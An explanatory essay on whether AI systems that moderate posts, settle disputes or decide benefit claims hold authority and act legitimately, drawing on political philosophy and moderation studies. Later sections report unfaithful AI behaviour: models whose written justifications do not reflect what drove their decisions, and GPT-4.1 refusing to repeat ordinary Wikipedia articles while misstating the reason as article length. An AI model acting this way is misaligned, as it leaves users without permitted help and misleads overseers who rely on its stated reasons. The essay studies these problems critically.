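# When AI systems decide about people: public rules, contestable reasons and appeals

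## Authority, legitimacy and the decisions now left to AI systems

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as whether a post stays online, whether a driver keeps an account with a delivery platform, or whether a family gets help with the rent. Some of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. Others are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, which can now process a rulebook and a case file and write a ruling. The *deployer* is the institution that uses the system, as distinct from the company that built it. Political philosophers have separate terms for lacking the right to decide and for deciding in the wrong way, and a deployer can have either fault without the other.

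### Power, authority and legitimacy

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. A bank that can refuse a mortgage has power over the applicant, who has no comparable power over the bank. Software tends to concentrate this power among fewer people. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the head of the company that owns COMPAS can do so by telling the engineers to build in one conception of fairness instead of another.

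*Authority* is the right to exercise power over someone. *Legitimacy* concerns how power is exercised, and power is legitimate when its holder keeps within the constraints that make its use rightful. A traffic warden with a valid appointment who tickets only the cars of people she dislikes has authority but uses it illegitimately. An impostor in a borrowed uniform who tickets every badly parked car, strictly by the book, keeps within the constraints but has no authority. Whether parking fines serve a good purpose is a separate question from both. Lazar calls authority, legitimacy and purpose the "who", "how" and "what" questions respectively, and argues that a good enough purpose may sometimes outweigh failings in the other two, though those failings remain.

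On the "how" question, Lazar argues that the powerful should have no more power than their task needs. They should follow clear rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and answer it. Some mechanism must also hold them to these standards, and part of it is *contestability*, a person's practical ability to challenge a wrong decision and get it reversed. Lazar derives a demand for *publicity* from these standards, meaning that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them are entitled to govern and do so legitimately.

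The question of who should decide becomes harder once a machine makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, because some theories tie authority to skill. Joseph Raz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out, held that we normally show that one person has authority over another by showing that the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first's directives than by judging for himself. On this view, a record of accuracy could count towards a right to decide. Lazar disagrees, arguing that competence may give someone a strong claim to authority, but the political community must still license them, and for governing power that requires democratic authorisation. If Lazar is right, accuracy alone cannot entitle a city or its software supplier to rule on anybody's claim.

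The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the liberty to issue and enforce directives from the power to place people under a duty. A benefits office usually asserts both the liberty to refuse a claim and the power to oblige claimants to declare their income. When it wrongly finds undeclared income, it withholds money and also accuses the claimant of breaking a duty.

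Social scientists often use the word "legitimacy" differently. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if the people under it had faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legality. A plainer name for this is *perceived legitimacy*. In its normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that a regime can fail to meet however much its subjects admire it. Perceived legitimacy can easily rise without any improvement in normative legitimacy. For example, a deployer might make its refusal letters warmer and find that more claimants call the process fair, even though the same people still lose as much money for the same bad reasons.

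Some theorists resist a sharp split between whether people believe a power is legitimate and whether it is justified. David Beetham objected to Weber that a power's legitimacy depends on whether it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not on whether they believe it is legitimate. Jürgen Habermas argued that general theories of justification are detached from history, while a purely historical understanding provides no standard for judging legitimacy. These objections give surveys some weight as evidence, because any justification addressed to claimants must meet, among other things, their own views of what a fair procedure requires. However, a high approval rating does not prove that a procedure meets those requirements.

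### Moderating, adjudicating and gatekeeping

Lazar defines governing as choosing an institution's norms, putting them into practice and enforcing them. AI systems now do at least three jobs of this sort: *moderating* (removing speech or accounts from a platform), *adjudicating* (settling disputes or claims) and *gatekeeping* (admitting or refusing people).

Content moderation is the largest example. By June 2026, AI was doing half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the company planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta's newer tools run on large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves the final decision on appeals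 against disabled accounts to people.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the change has gone. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people did and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be true, because moderation can become more accurate overall while becoming less accurate in particular languages.

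AI is now used in adjudication, including arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute submit to a private judge. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported that a Canadian decision set aside one award for over-reliance on AI. AI is also used for gatekeeping. The American company Promise supplies a system that screens low-income households' applications for help with energy bills. In its first month, the system sped up approval for nearly 14,000 applicants, according to *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, by two of the company's engineers, Rachapudi and Knospe. Florida's lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food aid, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and from 2027 stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks will add to state offices' workload.

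The jobs overlap. An office that rules on a benefit claim decides who gets into a programme, and to do that it has to settle facts much as an arbitrator does.

### How three kinds of system reach a decision

What a person can find out about a decision depends on the type of system used to make it, and talking about "AI" in general hides this. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41 percent of the papers drew conclusions more general than the system they studied could support.

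A *scoring model* turns facts about a person into a number. One common recipe, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

The *x*s are the facts, such as months of rent arrears, and the *b*s are weights that the software estimates from past cases. The institution then picks a threshold and acts on everyone whose *p* reaches it. Picking the threshold is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more of the people the institution is looking for but also more people by mistake. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect its weights and see which variables raise a score, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, though most readers could not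 follow a formula with thousands of variables.

A *classifier* sorts items into classes, such as allowed and forbidden. Like a scoring model, it learns from past cases, but it often works on raw text or images and can have millions of unnamed internal numbers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence in content moderation. Experts write guidelines, and annotators use them to label a large set of posts. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the patterns in those labels. The model can then classify new posts without help.

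The model is trained on labelled examples, not on the written rule, and it infers a boundary from what the forbidden examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It therefore learns the annotators' disagreements and misreadings along with the rule, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. Training data can also introduce bias. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants, built from ten years of résumés, that had come to mark down applications alluding to women's colleges or women's sports. No single rule inside the model contained the bias, so an auditor had to look for it in the outcomes.

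With a language model, the policy becomes part of the input, so staff change a rule by editing the policy's text. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt, a prompt being the text the model responds to. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical format, in which the software joins an instruction, the policy and the content into one text, and the model returns a label, a probability and a written rationale.

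A language-model *agent* works through a case in steps, using tools to open documents, look things up and run calculations. In Promise's system, the model reads income documents and applies the programme's rules, while hand-written code does the arithmetic and looks up the income limits, so that a family cannot lose its aid because the model added wrongly. Reviewers validate the straightforward cases and take over the complex ones. Promise reports precision above 96 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for human reviewers. Precision usually means the share of positive findings that are correct, so it does not count eligible people whom the system fails to approve. Promise's agent recommends approvals and passes on doubtful cases, but another deployer could set up a similar agent to refuse applications.

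A model given a policy may still apply it badly. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its own policy-reading model. Palla and colleagues warn that using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing the punctuation, can significantly affect the output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor rewording of a policy can change decisions about the same content.

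Unlike earlier scoring models and classifiers, language models produce written reasons along with their decisions. A scoring model yields a number and a classifier yields a label, so anyone who wants a reason has to reconstruct one. A language model gives reasons, but it can produce equally fluent ones for the opposite decision. OpenAI says developers can review its model's written reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues are more wary. They warn that nothing guarantees such text reflects the basis of the decision, and that its persuasiveness may lead officials to rely on it too much. A *faithful explanation* names what actually drove the output, and good prose is not evidence that an explanation does so.

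### A refused claim for housing benefit

An invented case brings these distinctions together. A city pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes. Claimants must declare all their income, but the repayment of a loan does not count as income. The city has set up a language-model agent that receives the rules and each claimant's form, tenancy agreement and bank statements, decides the claim and writes the letter. One claimant lent a friend €1,200 the year before she applied, and the friend repaid her in three transfers of €400 during the months her bank statements cover. The agent treats the transfers as undeclared income and refuses her claim. The letter to her is courteous and clear, and it gives undeclared income as the reason.

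The law gives the city authority to decide such claims, and there is nothing wrong with the rule, but the decision rests on a factual mistake. The woman is best placed to correct it, with a message from the friend or a record of the original payment. She can do so only if she learns that those three transfers counted against her.

Suppose the transfers had little to do with the outcome, and the agent would have refused her anyway over a gap in her tenancy papers. She could then prove the loan beyond doubt and still lose. A *contestable reason* has to be specific enough to rebut, and it has to have driven the decision, so that a successful rebuttal changes the outcome. If the city had used a scoring model or a classifier, she might have received only a result and known that she was missing a reason, but the agent's letter appears to give her one.

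Slightly different income figures on two aid applications can be enough to remove an eligible person from a programme, Axios reports, and people whom a state has wrongly turned down can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility. The office responsible cannot always help them. The lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He found that for more than a year and a half after the state began using the algorithm, nobody on its staff could explain how it worked.

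For the woman with the three transfers, it matters most whether she can know the rule, learn the real reason for the decision, and get the decision changed.

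## Why those who hold power must publish rules and give reasons

Few people would deny that the city should tell the woman whose housing benefit it refused which rule it applied and what it found in her bank statements. Philosophers disagree about why, and the answer affects what the city has to do. A good letter and a helpful caseworker might be enough if the city owes reasons mainly to her, but if it owes them mainly to the public, it must also let outsiders examine the whole decision system, even when no claimant complains.

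### From power to publicity

Lazar starts from three values he calls democratic. Individual liberty is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality exists when people recognise one another as moral equals and their institutions support that standing. Collective self-determination is a community's ability to shape the terms of its shared life. Power over others is presumptively in tension with all three. If an official can cut off a tenant's rent support and the tenant can do nothing comparable in return, the tenant risks wrongful interference and ranks below the official. If the official has the same power over a whole neighbourhood, then to that extent the neighbourhood does not govern itself.

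Lazar argues that a good purpose can outweigh these complaints only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. He therefore thinks power-holders always have reason to answer the complaints directly, by using power properly and having the right to use it.

His standards for using power properly apply at three stages. Limits on power apply before the decision. For example, a housing office might be allowed to read bank statements to establish a claimant's income, but not to judge how she spends it. The decision itself must be consistent and follow due process. Afterwards, someone must be able to challenge it and, ultimately, to replace officials who repeatedly fail to meet these standards.

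Publicity follows most easily from the last stage, because nobody can hold an office to its standards without being able to tell whether it has met them. This reason alone would still allow secrecy until a court asks questions. Lazar replies that people regain some equality with officials by limiting what officials may do, and lose it again when officials act in secret. In his view, social relations consist partly in how people understand them, so someone who cannot tell whether others treat her as an equal does not have equal relations with them. This step is the most disputable in the argument, because an office that secretly treated every claimant impeccably would arguably leave them unsure of their equality without depriving them of it. But claimants could not rely on such treatment, which is itself a good reason to demand publicity.

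Lazar makes a separate argument about the right to decide, comparing that right to consent. It is doubtful that consent counts when given in ignorance, and the same doubt applies to authorising someone to use power in secret. Other people also need to be able to verify consent. A neighbour who sees a stranger driving off in your car has reason to stop him, unless the stranger can show that you lent him the keys. People can also withdraw consent, but this is hard to do if they do not know whether it is still in force.

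Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up someone else's litter. An order from a constable with authority would give the passer-by some reason to obey and bystanders some reason not to interfere. But this constable cannot prove her appointment to anyone, and Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give her authority. One could object that she has authority and merely lacks proof of it, but even then the town should have kept a list.

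For an automated decision, the equivalent of the list is an audit trail that links the decision to whoever made it, and that person or body to a democratic mandate. Copyright enforcement shows what can happen without one. Governments left much of it to online platforms, which are typically immune from liability for pirated material if they promptly block it. The platforms' filters predictably remove more than the law requires, and Lazar says this rewrites copyright law without anyone having authorised it.

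### What the public can ask to see

Lazar holds that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community. If an office reaches the correct result without authority, the person concerned may have little to complain about, but everyone else has lost some control over who exercises power and how. The city therefore does not have to explain every decision unprompted, as long as it can do so when asked. Where each decision matters little but the total effect is large, as with the ranking of social media posts, explaining the whole system may be more useful than explaining any one result. The explanation has to enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the city is using its power properly, which does not require the mathematics inside the model.

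Such a citizen would first want to know which rules the system applies, and whether anyone changed them to make automation easier. Australia's "Robodebt" system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, then sent thousands of them notices to repay benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including fortnights when she had rightly claimed support. Lazar objects that the system applied a rule it should not have applied, which people discovered only when they learned how the system worked.

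The citizen could also ask whether the system used appropriate evidence, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and whether an equally good model would have decided differently. Value judgements matter too, because officials act in the community's name. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a test of four language models on three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. In two versions, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to make the sacrifice, while the other three models were quite willing. A trolley problem is very different from a rent claim, but the result suggests that changing supplier could bring in different values without any vote on them.

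People who know how a system works may exploit it. Lazar accepts that this risk can sometimes override the demand for explanation, but notes that elected representatives can inspect sensitive details in private, as they do with military secrets. Publishing the conditions for a benefit carries little of this risk, because a tenant who learns that she must declare her wages and then does so is following the rules. The risk is greater when an office publishes the signals it uses to identify suspected fraud.

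### A right that belongs to the claimant

Vredenburgh (2022) begins *The Right to Explanation* with the case of teachers who were fired. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a constraint on what decision-makers may do. A constraint qualifies only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives, and imposes no burdens that anyone affected could reasonably reject. The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to tell rule-makers what one needs, plan one's conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers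 to account for mistakes. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever naming his crime, so he can do none of these things. The interest is weightiest in hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot reasonably avoid.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfairness. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they could not learn from a score alone what the employer thought it measured or whether that was relevant to the job. They need to know the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.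 To plan ahead, they also need to know what generally helps people to meet it.

The cost condition is harder to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, few people can use a detailed one, and tailoring one to every individual would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a high-level account of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

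The right is stronger when the stakes are higher, and it does not apply to trivial decisions. When an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to comply. It leaves more room for abstract explanations when the institution distributes opportunities, such as jobs. Vredenburgh finds this difference in American law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every adverse credit decision, while employers must justify a hiring practice once there is evidence of discrimination.

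Lazar and Vredenburgh would give the refused claimant different things. Lazar would require the city to show the council, or any competent resident who asked, that its agent applies the enacted income rule, including the exception for loan repayments, and that someone with authority approved the agent's use. He would also let her see the evidence against her, because due process is one of his standards for using power properly. Vredenburgh would give her a personal claim to be told the rule and the grounds for applying it, and someone to help her respond.

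Neither theory guarantees that the woman learns about the three transfers. Vredenburgh supports high-level explanations with the example of Robodebt, where publishing the averaging method allowed people to correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. That worked because one bad rule had caused all those mistakes. The city's rule is sound, but its agent misread three transfers. The woman could learn from a copy of the rule that loan repayments do not count as income, but not that the agent had counted hers. Lazar's system-level explanation would also omit the agent's error, so she depends on his due process standard or on a caseworker who can open her file.

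Other philosophers reject the right or limit it. *No right to an explanation* argues that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker discovers the right criteria along the way, these requirements conflict with making accurate decisions. An editor choosing between first novels would probably choose worse if she had to commit to checkable criteria in advance. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation. Their objection hardly applies to housing benefit, because the law sets the criteria beforehand, and legality is itself a reason to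 explain how the city applied them.

### Accuracy and the double standard

Lazar disputes the view that accuracy matters far more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient would sensibly choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand, but Lazar objects that the same reasoning would also justify obeying a wise and benign dictator. He adds that in medicine, unlike in many other uses of power, researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. By contrast, when a court detains a defendant because a model predicts rearrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

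That last point is weaker for the housing claim, because the three transfers either repaid a loan or did not, and the city could measure how often its agent gets such questions right. But an accuracy rate does not show which decisions are wrong. If the city decides 50,000 claims and gets 98 percent right, 1,000 households receive a wrong decision, and none of them can learn this from the overall figure. A household given specific reasons can recognize the error, because it often knows facts that the office does not.

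A system can also be accurate on grounds that should not count. Democratic theorists have proposed that an authority must connect the outcome to the relevant facts and the applicable rules in a way that the people affected can follow, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adopts this test. A model trained on past cases may fail it. Suppose tenants on one street have often hidden income. A model might catch more undeclared income by counting a claimant's address against her, but the rule concerns what she did, and living near people who hid income is not evidence that she hid any.

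This still allows opaque tools at some steps. How a program reads the amounts on a scanned bank statement may be as hard to explain as how a clerk recognises a 4, which nobody asks the clerk to explain. Some theorists would allow such tools if the reasons for introducing them are public and appeals do not themselves rely on automated decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) rejects opaque AI that largely replaces decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. It allows opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, if someone can still explain the decision.

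Lazar argues that legitimacy does not require access to officials' private thoughts. An office can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it recorded, whether it treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. It can be asked for the same things when it uses software. This is his main answer to defenders of automation, who often say that demanding more of a machine looks like a double standard, because human officials may not know their own motives and may invent respectable reasons afterwards. He also thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy. Vredenburgh, too, applies her right to both bureaucracies and algorithms, and holds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict.

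Software's mistakes can spread further than a caseworker's, which is also a reason to be stricter with it. A caseworker who wrongly treats loan repayments as income affects only the claims she handles, and a colleague who decides similar claims differently might notice. If the city sends every claim to the same agent, the same mistake can reach every claimant, with no colleague's decisions to compare it against.

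### Who licensed the system

A city that explains every decision well may still lack the right to let a particular company's system make those decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) focus on this right in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, using "legitimacy" for what Lazar calls authority. Like Lazar, they deny that skill is enough. Being better with money than your friend does not entitle you to manage your friend's finances. In their view, researchers who judge automated systems by fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise examine how someone uses power but skip the question of why that person holds it.

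Stone and Mittelstadt think a new program needs a fresh justification only when automation changes the power itself or brings in someone new. An insurer that already has legal permission to price policies may keep it when it switches to a model. In the housing example, the city has legal authority to decide claims, but a supplier's engineers may never have had authority to decide how to treat a payment that the bank statement does not explain. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to supply the missing authority.

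The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and many would struggle to understand it if they did. They also cannot easily refuse. A defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores, and the only school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away for a family. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so a theory based on consent would leave them the most exposed to systems that lack authority. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works at best for low-stakes uses.

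Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, is hard to apply to automated decisions. It requires justifications that no reasonable citizen would reject, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Rawls intended it for the basic terms of a constitution, where agreement is easier to find. Automated decisions raise narrower questions, such as how many wrongful detentions a court should accept to prevent one more offence. Reasonable people disagree about that, and shared principles such as equality before the law do not determine the number.

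Democratic authorisation can work despite such disagreement because it gives citizens equal influence over the decision without requiring them to agree. Voters do not need to design the software. Legislatures authorise insurers and set limits on them without fixing individual premiums, and they could do the same for automated decisions while leaving technical choices to experts. In real democracies, money and education give some citizens more influence than others, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat this as a matter of degree. In the published version of their article, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) call democratic authorisation more promising and more broadly applicable than the other two.

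Private companies object that they owe people less than states do, because customers accept their terms and can leave. Lazar doubts that such acceptance matters much. The data one person shares may let a company draw conclusions about others who never agreed, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable alternative. States also rely on companies to enforce laws such as copyright. The objection succeeds where people really can leave. A hobby forum that bans a member for bad jokes owes him little. But a delivery platform that suspends a driver may have taken away her living, and Vredenburgh's right would cover her if she had no real alternative to such platforms.

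Abiri adds that good procedures do not give a company the right to govern. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of its moderation decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Such a body can make moderation less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

### Legitimacy as recognition

By "legitimacy" Abiri means perceived legitimacy. He thinks regulators should aim at it directly, because a safe and accurate system can still provoke resistance if people do not recognise its authority. He proposes three principles:

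- *Integration* places rule-making in institutions that the community already treats as authoritative, such as legislatures and agencies, and could extend to public authorship of the rules that AI models follow.
- *Familiarity* puts rules and reasons in forms that local people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook in one fixed place with a record of every change.
- *Contestation* gives people a second look by an impartial body, with published deadlines, access to the necessary records and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

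For the refused claimant, these would mean an income rule adopted by the council, a page where she could find the exception for loans, and a reviewer who could see how the agent had classified her three transfers. They would also help satisfy Lazar's publicity requirement.

Recognition is an unreliable test of whether the city has succeeded, however, because people may accept power that nothing justifies. Abiri cites research in China in which formal legality, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, raised perceived legitimacy even for online censorship. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the problem to be worse with automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions that have become part of daily life. Abiri recognizes the danger and warns against consultation without influence and appeals that never change anything. Public approval alone is not enough to identify such failures,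 so one has to examine what the procedures do.

Approval may also reflect a wish for a particular outcome rather than a wish to take part. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants paid tax on their earnings to fund a charity and could buy more influence over which charity received the money. They paid more when they got more influence, but it seems they mostly did so to direct the money to causes they liked. This does not refute the case for democratic authorisation, which rests on equality and not on how much people enjoy having a say.

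### When the system outstrips the people it governs

Reasons lose much of their purpose if the people receiving them cannot judge them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls's theory requires that citizens be able to follow the justifications they receive. Raz's theory ties authority to how well it helps people act on reasons they already have. It does not require people to follow an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess the authority's record.

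Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might solve two of these by keeping the authority within its remit and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two would need new political theory, because people could not follow the authority's public justifications and could not effectively contest what it did, which would leave them dominated by it however kindly it behaved. The usual safeguards would also start to fail together, since they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

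The housing agent is far from this. It might read documents faster and more accurately than any caseworker, but the dispute is about a rule that people wrote and three payments that the claimant understands better than anyone. A more capable system should be able to explain more easily which payments it counted and why.

The difficulty would arise if a system made better decisions on grounds that nobody could follow. The city could then rely on the system's track record, as Raz's theory might allow, but only while people had some independent way to check the results. Claims under a rule the council adopted raise a more basic problem. If nobody can connect the system's ground for refusing a claim to that rule, the city has no basis for saying it applied the rule.

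## Publishing the rules and checking that the system follows them

The city's two-sentence income rule requires claimants to declare all their income and does not count loan repayments as income. The agent also follows a prompt that someone at the city or its supplier wrote around this rule, perhaps adding that regular transfers from a private person usually count as income. Someone also decided how sure the agent must be before it refuses a claim, and which version of the model to run. Any of these choices can make the *operative rule*, the one the system's decisions actually follow, differ from the published rule. If the prompt contains the line about regular transfers, the refused claimant could know the published rule and still not understand her letter.

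### From the policy to the prompt

Published policies can be long and still omit the rules used to decide cases. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. They wanted to give language models Bluesky's whole policy, including the labels for harmful content, the reasons behind them, and the detailed rules and exceptions for applying them. But Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers substituted those of Hive, a commercial service that applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

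The researchers then tested the models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers had labelled every post, and a third had settled their disagreements. Given only the labels and their definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. A user who had read only the definitions would therefore have had a poor idea of which posts would be flagged.

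The table gives results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with the full policy in the prompt. Recall (*R*) is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system finds, and F1 combines it with precision (*P*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

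Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system. The models do find more harmful posts, but 45 percent of the posts Gemini flagged were acceptable in the researchers' judgment, while Bluesky's system flagged no acceptable posts in this sample. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so a few posts either way would change these figures. Which system is better depends on how much a wrongly removed post matters compared with a missed insult, and F1 does not measure that.

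A deployer can also leave out the rules and show the model past decisions instead. The best version of this method worked about as well, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini 3.5, but cost roughly three times as much. It also makes publication harder, because the rule the model applies depends on the chosen examples. The deployer would have to publish those too and explain how it selects them. If the software picks different examples for each post, two users may face different rules.

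A user who read the full prompt could not always tell how a model would apply it. The researchers asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Of the 177 rules, 40 percent never appeared in either model's answers. Some may not have been relevant, and quoting a rule does not prove that it drove the decision. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The prompt contained both, so a user who had read it could not have known which one a model would follow.

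The model may also receive instructions that the deployer did not write. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that the company that built the model can rank its own instructions above the deployer's, and that the higher-ranked ones are supposed to prevail in any conflict. A rule that a community intends as binding is therefore only one instruction among others that the community does not control. Neumann and colleagues also worry that communities will start rewording their guidelines to suit what the model can follow. They ran no experiment and do not measure how often either happens. Their argument still means that the city would have to publish its whole prompt, including any examples, and disclose whether the supplier's instructions rank above it.

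### Where the line falls

Many moderation systems produce a score and so need a threshold. OpenAI publishes the categories that its moderation tool looks for, such as hate and harassment. But the tool returns probabilities, so a user who knows the categories still does not know what threshold a platform applies.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared stated policies with decisions about reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. The policy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for personal characteristics. On a plain reading, that excludes reclaimed slurs, but Llama Guard often flagged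 them, nearly always as hate. Another system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority view. They scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities. The annotators had an advantage because they were instructed to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a platform often cannot know. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind today's best. But platforms choose among systems like these, and Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post stays up depends more on the platform's choice of supplier than on any stated policy.

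The researchers also tried to correct the systems by changing the prompt. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy, and they treated anything above 0.5 as a violation. When they added that reclaimed language is allowed, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, partly because the system had become more lenient about everything, much as if the threshold had been raised. With the general models, adding definitions changed the written justifications more than the decisions. The justifications used more words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", even where the decisions got worse. A deployer that checked only the justifications could easily believe its correction had worked.

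At this step, a deployer would have to publish the cut-off and how many mistakes of each kind it produces. The city would have to publish how often the agent wrongly refuses a claim and how often it wrongly pays one.

### When the model changes

A supplier can change a model while the deployer's policy and prompt stay the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system to detect such changes from outside (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). About every two weeks, it prompted chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and recorded which ones they refused. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent.

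The averages hid sudden shifts. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion. Each topic had about ten articles, so these jumps involve only a few refusals. Dai and colleagues therefore reran some abortion requests 100 times on GPT-4.1. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused it in the regular checks. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but they can only speculate about why.

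GPT-4.1's stated reasons did not help explain its refusals. In about 70 percent of them, the reason given was the length of the article. It refused an article about the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet the data up to early September include more than 380 cases in which it repeated a longer article.

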